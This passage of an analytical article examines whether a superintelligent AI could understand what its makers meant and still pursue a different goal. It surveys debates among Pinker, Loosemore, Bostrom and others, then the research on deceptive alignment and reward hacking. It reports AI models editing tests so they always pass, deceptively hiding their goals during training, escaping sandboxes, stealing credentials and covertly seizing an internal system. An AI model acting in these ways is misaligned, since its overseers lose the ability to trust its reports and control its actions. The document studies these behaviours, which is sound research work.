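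In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker also describes the failure as a misunderstanding. He calls such scenarios self-refuting, partly because of what they assume about the people who build the machine. The machine, he objects, is supposed to be brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet it causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argues that interpreting what a speaker intends in context and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals are both part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them.

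Pinker is right about interpretation, and that makes a misreading superintelligence hard to believe in. But some of his examples don't involve misreading. He imagines a machine that controls the water level behind a dam and floods a town, "not caring about the people who drowned". That machine hasn't misunderstood anything, and it has no conflicting goals, because the water level is its only goal. Earlier in the essay, Pinker insists that being smart is not the same as wanting something. That principle applies to wanting to do what a speaker meant as well as to wanting to dominate the world.

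Pinker's view of intelligence also weakens his charge. He describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with its own knowledge, and says computers may work on some problems and never on others. On that view, a machine could be excellent at rewiring brains and poor at conversation.

### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore argued that the machine in these stories is self-contradictory, whatever anyone thinks of its values. He named the kind of machine the stories assume Canonical Logical AI. It represents things in the world as symbols, combines the symbols into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives new statements by fixed rules. Its goals are statements in the same notation, and it tries to maximise a utility function.

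His next premise is that people who tell the stories give this machine a "doctrine of logical infallibility". Once the machine has reached a conclusion, it won't reconsider because of context, even when there is evidence that its reasoning went wrong. The conclusion itself can still be uncertain, for example that a plan has an 80% chance of success.

The third premise is that a superintelligence would know how fallible it is. Some of its symbols would be only loosely connected to the world. Loosemore's example is [infelicity], and he asks whether the machine could point to an infelicity and be sure that it was one. The machine's probabilities would contain errors. It could not search every possibility, so its conclusions would sometimes depend on where it stopped searching. Engineers might be changing its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects.

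So the machine treats its conclusions as infallible even though it knows they can be wrong. Loosemore held that no coherent intelligence could tolerate this contradiction, let alone one that nobody can stop.

Loosemore expected defenders to deny that they assume this doctrine, so he offered a test. The programmers tell the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error that makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example, and that the drip is therefore called off. The story continues only if the machine answers "I don't care." He also quoted a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, Helm, which compares superintelligence to a "Golem Genie" with enormous power that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. Loosemore took this literalness to be the same doctrine.

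Loosemore preferred an alternative he called swarm relaxation intelligence. A person listening to a friend in a noisy bar uses the sound of the words, the grammar, the topic and the movement of the friend's lips, none of them decisive, and settles on the sentence that fits them best overall. Loosemore thought a machine could think this way too, with many small elements adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and that its motives could work the same way. The drip would fit one constraint, that happy people feel pleasure, but clash with nearly everything else the machine associated with happiness. He counted the seven billion humans as intelligences of this kind, and said that no logic-based machine had come near the human level.

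He concluded that even the worst-designed machine would make itself safe. In his view, a logic-based superintelligence would notice the contradiction in its own design and look for a compromise. The best compromise would be a design that takes as much context into account as possible, so the machine would turn itself into a swarm relaxation system and give the checking code a secure place.

### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

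The third premise is hard to dispute, but Loosemore's contradiction follows only if the machine *believes* it cannot err. A football referee knows that referees make mistakes and still lets a decision stand after the whistle has gone. This is consistent, because letting the decision stand is a policy, not a belief that referees cannot err.

Loosemore is right that a machine that refused to reconsider any of its conclusions could not defeat humanity. An ordinary general could beat it if, for example, it concluded on Monday that the opposing army was in the north and would not reconsider on Tuesday.

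Defenders of the story don't need the machine to be rigid about everything. Their main reply is that it can doubt all its beliefs and change them when the evidence changes, but its goal is not a belief and so cannot be mistaken in the same way. Suppose the machine scores outcomes by how much pleasure people feel, using its designers' definition of pleasure. The drip scores 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, while better housing and medicine are certain to score 60. Allowing for its own mistakes, the machine gives the drip a 90% chance of working, so the drip is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Then a chemist shows it that the chance is only 50%. The drip is now worth 50, so the machine chooses housing and medicine instead.

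This machine has no doctrine of infallibility. But suppose the chemist had said nothing, and the programmers had told the machine that they never meant that kind of pleasure. Even if the machine believed them, the drip would still be worth 90, because their protest is evidence about what they wanted, and its utility function does not refer to that.

Loosemore's imaginary conversation hides this, because the programmers in it use "error" in two senses. If the machine's reasoning is wrong, it ends up with a false belief, which it has every reason to correct, so "I don't care" would be a strange answer. That answer would be natural if the programmers had chosen the wrong goal, because their mistake doesn't make the machine's beliefs any less accurate. A machine that understands people so well and remains unmoved is not a contradiction, though how this could happen needs a separate explanation.

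Loosemore could build an argument on his own description of the machine. If its goals are statements in the same notation as its facts, a goal such as "make people happy" contains the symbol [happiness], and the machine may be as unsure what that symbol refers to as it is about [infelicity]. If the symbol means whatever people mean by the word, then "the drip would make people happy" is an ordinary belief, and screaming patients are evidence against it. The screams are not evidence against it if the symbol is shorthand for a fixed formula about brain chemistry. The happiness story usually leaves open which meaning is intended.

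A machine whose goal refers to what people want does respond to protest. Suppose that it aims to give people what they want, and is 99% sure that they want pleasure as its designers defined it. The drip scores 100 if this is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, while housing and medicine score 60 either way. The drip's expected score is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so a machine with no way of finding out more would go ahead. But once its confidence drops below about 96%, the drip's expected score is less than 60, and seeing people pull tubes out of their arms should lower its confidence well below that. The machine also has a reason to ask first, because the expected score is then 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 60 = 99.6, provided that asking doesn't reduce the score and people answer honestly.

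This is the part of Loosemore's case that holds up, and it is useful. A machine of this kind would consult its programmers, as he said any intelligent machine would, without needing a separate rule telling it to. Russell's remedy for the coffee robot relies on the same idea, and Hibbard's 2004 design was an early attempt at something similar. But builders have to choose this kind of goal, get it right, and decide what counts as evidence of what people want. If they let the machine treat approval from a rewired brain as good evidence, it can still do something terrible, however tentatively it holds its goal.

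The prediction that a badly designed machine would rewrite itself has the same problem. A machine with faulty reasoning has an incentive to repair that reasoning, because doing so would help it reach its goal. It has no such incentive to replace the goal, and by Omohundro's argument it has a reason to protect the goal. The rewrite would probably produce a machine that reasons better but has the same goal.

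Hibbard had made a similar prediction in 2006. He suggested that a machine with a permanent recogniser might infer that people would be happier if they could take on other physical forms, and change itself so that it still recognised them as human. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was putting himself in the machine's place. By the old recogniser's standards, people who had changed form might not count as people, and the machine would gain nothing by changing itself to recognise them.

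The contrast between logic and weak constraints does not justify the prediction either. Spreading a machine's motives over many constraints does make it less likely that one badly worded definition will decide everything, but those constraints must still include concern for what people want and give it enough weight. Loosemore's seven billion examples include people who know what others want and hurt them anyway. Nor does rigid logic explain the smiley story, in which the machine's values come from a trained neural network. His count of zero is more useful as a warning about confident predictions. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and nobody has written their goals down as a list of statements, so an argument based on such a list does not automatically apply to them.

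### Which versions contradict themselves

| Version of the story | What is wrong with the machine | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It fills the galaxy with molecular smileys because it cannot tell them from faces | It lacks a distinction that it needs in order to make them | Contradicts itself |
| It never revises any conclusion, and it out-plans humanity | It cannot learn from its mistakes | Contradicts itself, since a superintelligence would have to learn from mistakes in nearly every domain |
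| It is better than people at every cognitive task, and sincerely believes that they asked for the drip | It misreads the request | Contradicts itself |
| It is better than people at nearly everything except interpreting requests, and keeps believing that they asked for the drip while they fight it | It misreads the request and all the protests | Possible, but very unlikely |
| Its goal is a fixed definition or a trained recogniser, which the drip or the smileys satisfy | It disregards what people meant | Consistent |
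| It tries to find out what people want, but accepts approval that it has forced on them | Its builders gave it a bad rule for reading the evidence | Consistent |

Misreading is more plausible when the machine acts before anyone can object. The machine that was 99% sure would have gone ahead with the drip if it had no way to ask, and if the drug worked at once and permanently, the protests that would have changed its decision might never come. But this scenario requires a machine that can impose an irreversible plan on everyone and yet has never come across any sign that people would mind. A machine that had learned from even a small part of what people have written about drugs, freedom and happiness would have come across many such signs.

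## Understanding an intention without sharing it

A telephone salesman usually knows that the person on the line wants him to go away, but he keeps talking because his pay depends on sales. In the main reformulation of the happiness story, the machine similarly knows what its makers meant by "happy" but pursues something else. It disregards their intention instead of misreading it, so the story no longer makes the machine seem both skilled with people and stupid about them.

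The calculation behind the commuter's choice between bus and bicycle shows how this could work. The world model gives P(*o* | *a*), the probability of each outcome *o* if the agent carries out plan *a*, and the utility function gives U(*o*), the value the agent assigns to that outcome. The agent chooses the plan with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes. What people meant by an instruction is a fact about the world, so beliefs about it affect only the probabilities. Correcting such a belief changes the agent's choice only if the utility function refers to what people meant, or to something that depends on it, such as whether they switch the machine off.

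### Same predictions, different choices

Suppose engineers reward a machine for the number of smiles a camera counts. Plan A, a series of free concerts, scores 100 on this measure and has a 0.99 chance of winning people's approval. Plan B, which paralyses their faces, scores 1,000 and has a 0.01 chance. If approval adds *w* to the machine's utility, plan A is worth 100 + 0.99*w* and plan B is worth 1,000 + 0.01*w*. The machine prefers the concerts only if *w* exceeds about 918.

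| Weight on approval (*w*) | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | Paralysis |
| 500 | 595 | 1,005 | Paralysis |
| 1,000 | 1,090 | 1,010 | Concerts |

The machine makes the same predictions in every row. Better predictions would hardly help, because even a machine certain that people would approve of A and reject B would need to give approval a weight above 900 to choose the concerts. At a weight of 500, approval counts toward the choice, but not enough to change it.

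A weight large enough for one set of plans may also be too small for another. Suppose the machine with a weight of 1,000 later thinks of a plan that yields 10,000 units and has a 0.01 chance of approval. That plan is worth 10,010, so the machine drops the concerts. More capable machines can think of more plans, so a machine could become dangerous as it improved, even if its goal stayed the same.

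The arithmetic shows that disregarding an intention is consistent with understanding it, but it isn't evidence of how much weight a real machine would give to approval. Engineers could also make approval a condition that every plan must meet, instead of something the machine can trade for smiles. That would rule out paralysis, provided the machine couldn't meet the condition by forcing people to approve.

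### Bostrom's reply

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a machine that is programmed to make people happy and pursues that goal in a way nobody wanted. He expects readers to object that such an intelligent machine must know what its programmers meant. He agrees that it might, but argues that its final goal would still be happiness as the code defined it, so it would care about what they meant only as a means to that goal. For example, it might find out what they meant so that it could pretend to share their aim until they could no longer stop it.

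Suppose the smile machine doesn't care about approval, but people who disapprove of a plan have a probability *s* of stopping it before it yields anything. The concerts are then worth 100 × (1 − 0.01*s*) and paralysis is worth 1,000 × (1 − 0.99*s*), so the concerts are better whenever *s* is above about 0.91. If its makers are watching closely enough to keep *s* above that level, the machine puts on concerts, just as one that cared a great deal about approval would.

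Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for bad outcomes in which an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner objected that "intention" is too vague here, because people use AI partly to find solutions they haven't thought of. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Its designers intended to build an excellent Go program, but they did not intend that move. Wolf-Brenner also imagined a vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning his diet and gets ham and cheese. It would be unfair to accuse the sandwich-maker of violating his intentions.

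These examples show that a definition of disregard has to refer to what the machine knows. It isn't enough that a plan surprises the makers, or that they dislike it for reasons the machine couldn't have known. The sandwich-maker disregards the request only if he knows that his customer is a vegetarian and serves ham anyway.

### "Then program it to do what I mean"

Rob Bensinger argued in a 2013 essay, partly in reply to Loosemore, that programmers can't simply tell a machine to do what they mean, even if it will eventually understand them. They have to write the first version of the machine, which he called the seed, before any superintelligence exists to interpret their words. An instruction such as "once you understand friendliness, become friendly" would have to be written in terms that the seed could already use. A superintelligence could find the mistakes in what they wrote, but it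 would have a reason to correct them only if the seed had been built to care about what its makers intended.

Bensinger also doubted that the indirect instruction would save labour, because working out what sentences mean in general might require working out what people want. The seed becomes more intelligent by improving software, which he argued is a different skill from understanding human values, and human programmers are much better at improving software. He accepted that code which reliably made a machine care about its makers' true intentions would solve the problem, but he thought that writing this code was the hard part.

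The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of making a machine behave morally. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, quotes Davis's argument that a master manipulator needs a good understanding of what people consider moral. Once a machine has that understanding, Davis argued, there is no obvious technical obstacle to making it behave morally. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not manipulate their preferences, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

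A machine that gave this rule enough weight would leave people's faces alone, and Davis is right that a manipulator has to understand morality. But he proposes to instruct the machine, and an instruction is just another fact in its world model unless it already has a reason to obey. Davis conceded that his method has to wait for an AI with a very powerful understanding, and by then the machine may already have a different goal.

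### A goal that comes before the understanding

Bostrom described a dilemma in which an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent anything that people value, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist any attempt to change its motives. One method he considered, motivational scaffolding, gives the machine a temporary goal while it learns and replaces that goal once its concepts are good enough to express a better one. According to the reading guide, leaving the machine switched off until it is intelligent enough probably wouldn't help, because it has to learn those concepts by interacting with the world.

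In the timing version of the happiness story, the makers miss their chance. The machine acquires a crude goal when it understands little, and then its understanding improves while the goal stays the same. By the time it knows what its makers wanted, it also knows that they would change its goal if they could see it. If Omohundro is right about goal protection, this gives it a reason to hide the goal. (Whether a general intelligence would keep such a goal after reflecting on it is a separate question.)

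Bostrom and Bensinger mostly had in mind goals that programmers write in code. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers how something similar could happen to a neural network. Training adjusts the network until it scores well on a training objective, but the network may come to search for plans that serve an objective of its own. Like the rule that counted molecular smileys as smiles, that objective needs to agree with the trainers' only on the training examples.

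One of their examples distinguishes what a network knows from what it pursues. Pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the training objective rewards the light. A network that pursues button presses gets the same score as one that pursues light, because both press the button as often as they can. But since the reward arrives only after the delay, a network could learn that the reward comes from the lamp and still pursue button presses.

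Hubinger and colleagues distinguish adopting the training objective as a goal, which they call internalization, from modelling it. A network that models the objective represents it among its beliefs but may have a different goal. Similarly, people now understand that natural selection favours genes that spread, but many choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution only as an evocative analogy.

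A network that models the training objective without adopting it can still score perfectly in training. In one example, a robot on a small grid is trained to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. The robot therefore reaches B most often by behaving as its trainers want until training ends, which is called deceptive alignment.

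Deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends beyond the current run, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that training will stop being a threat. The grid example assumes all three, and also that training replaces the robot's goal after a single mistake. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, makes only a small adjustment for each mistake. That gives the robot less reason to hide, but training also takes longer to correct it.

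Once the robot is hiding its goal completely, the goal has almost no effect on what the robot does in training, so training does little to change the goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe the goal as "crystallizing". The result may depend on whether the network learns to model the training objective before training can change its goal. Training might also make the goal point to the network's model of the objective, and the goal would then improve as the model did. They suggest that more paths lead to deception than to genuine agreement, but note that looking for opportunities to defect takes computation, which could count against deceptive networks. They call the analysis speculative.

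### Does a machine keep its goal in a separate place?

The smile example separates predictions from utilities, and the timing version assumes that a machine can improve its predictions without changing its goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training will produce deceptive AIs, describes a common picture in which a machine has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine". Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this picture in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that an AI learns many rules of thumb for different contexts, and that people may then describe its behaviour as pursuing a goal. They also argue that an engine able to serve any goal is inefficient, because it must carry information irrelevant to its present task.

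They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second network picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system considered more plans, they expect it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, because a network trained on past cases would rate that plan as very safe. They expect that considering more plans would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital administrator.

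This is a good objection to assuming that any system with an internal objective will scheme to achieve it, but it is less effective against disregard. The hospital system leaves the patient untreated, although the language model inside it could probably explain that the surgeons wanted to operate. The system contains that knowledge but doesn't use it to choose a plan, and this can happen without a goal slot that could hold any goal.

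Without a clear separation, however, it is harder to tell whether a system has disregarded an intention or misread it. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect a dry day or may not mind getting wet, and his choice alone doesn't show which. Researchers can learn more by asking a system to predict what people would approve of and then checking whether it acts on that prediction. They have run similar experiments on language models.

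### Does the goal stop changing early?

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, disputes the order of events in the timing version. Developers of language models begin with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict vast amounts of text, and only later train it to follow instructions. Wheaton argues that pre-training gives the network concepts of following directions and behaving ethically but is very unlikely to give it long-term goals, because these don't help it predict the next word. When goals begin to form, the network already has the right concepts, and training can simply direct the goals toward them.

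In Wheaton's view, this works even if the concepts are flawed. A network might aim to follow directions within ethical limits as it understands them, but misunderstand some of those limits. It can't pretend to share its trainers' aim, because it doesn't know that its own aim is different. Its mistakes lower its reward, so training improves the concept and the goal together. A network that wanted paperclips could pretend, because it would have separate concepts of what it wanted and what its trainers wanted.

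Language models learn human concepts early, which is a serious problem for any scenario in which a model acquires a crude goal before it understands people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that an AI can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. But he thinks that learning human concepts so early makes an AI more likely to have motives based on them.

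Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it helps, but not by much. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which makes success astronomically more likely but still hopeless. The comparison assumes that training is extremely unlikely to produce an acceptable goal, which Wheaton denies.

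Wheaton's estimate of less than 1% covers only deceptive alignment. He sets aside machines that directly pursue reward, which could still disregard what people meant. Carlsmith points out that human raters sometimes reward dishonest or manipulative answers. A network that understands its raters well could acquire the goal of getting high ratings, because that goal closely fits the training objective. Learning more about what the raters really wanted wouldn't correct this goal, because acting on that knowledge would sometimes lower the ratings.

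A machine can disregard an intention it understands even if its goal doesn't stop changing early in training. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes warns that continued training can make a machine's desires fit the reward function so closely that they also fit its errors. A machine rewarded for positive feedback might kidnap people's families to force them to give it. Developers could stop adjusting the desires sooner, but the desires might then be crude.

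Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that developers can easily get helpful and honest behaviour from language models because these models learn largely by imitating people. He expects future AIs to learn mainly from rewards, and to treat people as a resource to manipulate. If he is right, the good behaviour of language models is weak evidence about how those future AIs will behave.

### What the story must show about training

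The reformulated story has to explain how training produced a brilliant machine with the wrong goal, rather than how a machine could be both brilliant and obtuse. Carlsmith's report helps show what that would take. Suppose trainers reward a machine for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects it encounters. A machine whose goal is to collect anything gold will score just as well as one whose goal is to collect coins, however strongly the training favours high scores. If the trainers add gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins, the machine with the broader goal will go for the cupcakes and lose reward. Carlsmith calls this mundane adversarial training, because it uses only situations that trainers can create.

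Training may also leave room for behaviour that earns less than the highest possible reward, which Carlsmith calls slack. A machine could then keep a goal that sometimes lowered its score. But slack makes the machine's goal harder to predict, so a scenario that relies on slack needs a further reason to expect a dangerous goal.

A complete scenario must include what the training rewarded, what goal the machine acquired, and why training didn't remove the difference between the two. If the machine hid its goal, the scenario must also include how, before its trainers could correct it, the machine came to understand its situation and care about what happened after training. The goal must also continue to guide the machine's actions in unfamiliar situations, where a system that relies on rules of thumb might do something useless instead.

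In the dopamine drip scenario, trainers who reward a machine for cheerful faces can't safely test what it would do with the power to drug everyone, so its training won't include that situation. But they can easily give it lonely simulated patients and have it choose between a visitor and a sedative for each one. A machine that wanted only cheerful faces would often choose the sedative and lose reward. The scenario is therefore plausible only if the trainers left out such cases or rewarded the wrong choice, if training left the mistakes uncorrected, or if the machine already knew which choice its trainers wanted to see.

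## What language models show about knowing and complying

Language models make it possible to test whether a machine can understand what people want and still do something else. In 2023, some months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that, given the model's behaviour, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue what people intend.

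Barnett granted that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had never denied that an advanced AI would understand human values. His claim was about a judge of outcomes that builders could question about any situation and that would answer about as well as an ordinary person. A machine could understand people without providing this, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions in plain text and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally wrote.

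Barnett also collected evidence that people at MIRI had expected such a judge to be hard to obtain. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true but she doesn't survive. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a later talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's broom keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it pretty realistic as fiction about AI. Builders would still have to make a machine act on a model's judgment, but Barnett argued that if they can ask a model whether a flooded room is acceptable, they have most of what was missing in those stories.

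### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that MIRI had always been talking about getting something into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. He argued that human wishes have many unstated parts, and that a complicated target makes an already unreliable process more dangerous. He compared good predictions to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help, but whose absence isn't why people have failed to build one.

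Bensinger argued that preferences might be harder to get right because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A mistaken theory of human psychology leads to bad predictions, but an AI can be an excellent astronomer without caring about human welfare. Another participant objected that trainers can penalize bad conduct as heavily as false beliefs, for instance by devoting half of the training examples to doing the right thing. Bensinger replied that an AI with an unrelated goal would earn the same rewards if it believed that pleasing its trainers served that goal. This is possible, but it is the deceptive case again and needs the same extra assumptions.

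Soares questioned the judge itself. He argued that it is easy to know whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but hard to name something that stays good when a very powerful machine pursues it as far as it can. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is bad in a way that makes the judge rate it above every good plan. A planner that considers ten plans has about a one in 1,000 chance of finding such a plan. A planner that considers 100,000 has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one, and if it does, it will choose a bad plan because the judge rates it highest. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the second planner can't safely rely on it.

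Barnett thought that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at picking out what is worth pursuing. Soares replied that ordinary people can't do this directly either, though careful people might manage it indirectly by directing a machine to pursue whatever they would conclude after long thought. If the machine relied on a language model's picture of people instead, he expected small flaws in that picture to lead to large differences in the result. One commenter suggested that one side used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, and the other used it to mean what they would conclude after much more reflection. GPT-4 can provide a good deal of what people say they value, but much less of what they would value after that reflection.

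The first is enough for the happiness story. A present-day language model asked about the dopamine drip will say that people would hate it, so a builder who defines happiness by a formula about brain chemistry is ignoring a much better definition that is very easy to consult. Barnett's argument therefore weakens the versions of the story in which a crude hand-written definition causes the disaster. It weakens the versions in which training produces a different goal much less, and he did not claim otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares have kept to their position. They write in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that having a concept of goodness doesn't mean an AI is "animated by" it. They point out that ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them.

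### Agents with no idea of their designers

The first experiments on the question used much simpler systems. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published results from an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal.

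The CoinRun agent had no representation of its designers or of what they wanted. It received images and rewards, which fitted "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well. It couldn't have disregarded an intention it had no way to know about. The same is true of most older cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, mentions a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race. These agents show that a highly skilled system can pursue an unintended objective, but they are compatible with the view that understanding would have corrected the objective.

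### Cheating after being told not to

Language models can read an instruction not to cheat. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, added various sentences to a task and counted how often reward hacking followed. Rogero gives the results:

| Added to the instructions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
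| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

If the model had simply misunderstood the task, it should have improved a lot when METR told it to stick to the intended methods. The rise to 95% may be due to chance, but there is no sign that clearer wording solved the problem. The table doesn't show whether the model recognised that the designer hadn't intended its method.

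The written reasoning that many models produce before they act gives better evidence. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models in training that includes a search for the "simplest hack" and a plan to make a checking function always return true. According to the survey, some models' reasoning even mentions an instruction not to cheat before they break it, which is hard to describe as misreading.

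Models' written reasoning is more ambiguous in other cases. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman took this to suggest that models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Such a model may be making an excuse or may misunderstand what the user would accept, and its written reasoning doesn't always show which. So a model that reward hacks isn't necessarily disregarding what the user wants.

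Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed much of this ambiguity by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might specify a function that returns 4, while the test passes only if it returns 5. They told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions, such as by editing the test or writing code that recognised the test and gave it a special answer.

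OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they came from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files, and 2.9% when they came from LiveCodeBench, which uses short self-contained problems. Both figures are for the version in which a single expected answer had changed. In another version, the tests contradicted each other as well as the description. On the short problems in that version, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with a strict one, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape the code to pass it.

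The 92% is weak evidence that the model disregarded what the user wanted, because the loosest prompt asked it both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. A programmer given that request might also guess wrong about which half mattered more. But Zhong and colleagues also used a version of the strict prompt for the large projects, and GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests, compared with 66% under a looser prompt. So in most of those cases, telling the model clearly what the user wanted did not change the outcome.

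Zhong and colleagues gave the models the option of submitting a short message asking for human help, which ended the task at once. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the large projects fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. A model whose only goal was to pass the tests would have no reason to use this option, because it guarantees that the tests stay unpassed. The option eliminated about five-sixths of GPT-5's cheating, so most of that cheating looks more like a response to pressure to submit an answer than the pursuit of a fixed goal. However, a model aiming for a good grade might also have used the option if it predicted that the grader would approve.

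More recent models still cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave current coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, in an environment that contained no copy of the answer. Nearly all of the models searched for one anyway. They usually made an honest attempt first and started searching when they stopped making progress, and they searched most on the hardest tasks. Some models recognised that they were in a test environment and carried on.

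Gui regards this as a shortcut, "not a sign of intelligence", that the models learned in training environments where the answer really was available. That explanation fits cases where a model searches for an answer that isn't there. But Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke the behaviour, so its frequency is little guide to how often it happens in ordinary work. It is also less clear than in *ImpossibleBench* that the models were defying anyone. Engineers often look up how somebody else fixed a bug, and a customer who wants working software may be glad if they do. The examiner who set the task would object, because the point was to see whether the model could solve it.

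### What models learn from successful cheating

If a model raises its training score by cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat again. This is an observed process that moves a system away from an intention it can represent, which is one of the things the restated happiness story lacked.

Rogero describes an experiment by Axel Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, that resembles the smile-counting machine. They trained o3 on statements about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards, then looked at cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, increasingly so as its training progressed. It had information about people's wishes but gave those wishes too little weight to determine its choices.

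According to Rogero, Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model that had learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that reward hacks is then practising following its instructions, though dubious ones, instead of breaking them.

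Inoculation is imperfect, and why it works isn't well understood. Still, the model acts much the same with or without permission to cheat, but what it learns from those actions seems to depend on whether it had permission. If so, inoculation works partly through the model's grasp of what its trainers wanted, because a system that couldn't tell allowed cheating from forbidden cheating should learn the same thing from both.

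Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write flawed code, and the models began to call themselves Nazis and behave badly in other ways. Since bad behaviours go together, training a model to be good in one respect may improve it in others. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a positive update but a minor one, because they doubt that the results would be good if a superintelligence strongly pursued the direction inside the model that corresponds to "good".

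Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model about the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew it could exploit, as a plausible stand-in for training at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, left its confined environment, stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

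In one simulation, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and that everything outside the exercise was off limits. It described an outside system as real and then attacked it. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had rejected such an attack on ethical grounds, and then it attacked anyway. This behavior is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Because the researchers set out to produce a model like this, the experiment shows that training can produce one, but not how often this happens by accident.

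Something similar has happened outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking. For more than two months before that, OpenAI's models had exploited one of the company's internal systems to pass messages, and later to gain control of it. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. The company repaired the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to recent incidents of this kind.

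### A habit or a goal

None of this behavior matches that of the machine in the happiness story, which keeps its goal across situations and hides it while people are watching. Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader or didn't reward misbehavior. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought rewards beyond the task at hand, so it showed no sign of the longer-term goal that deceptive alignment requires.

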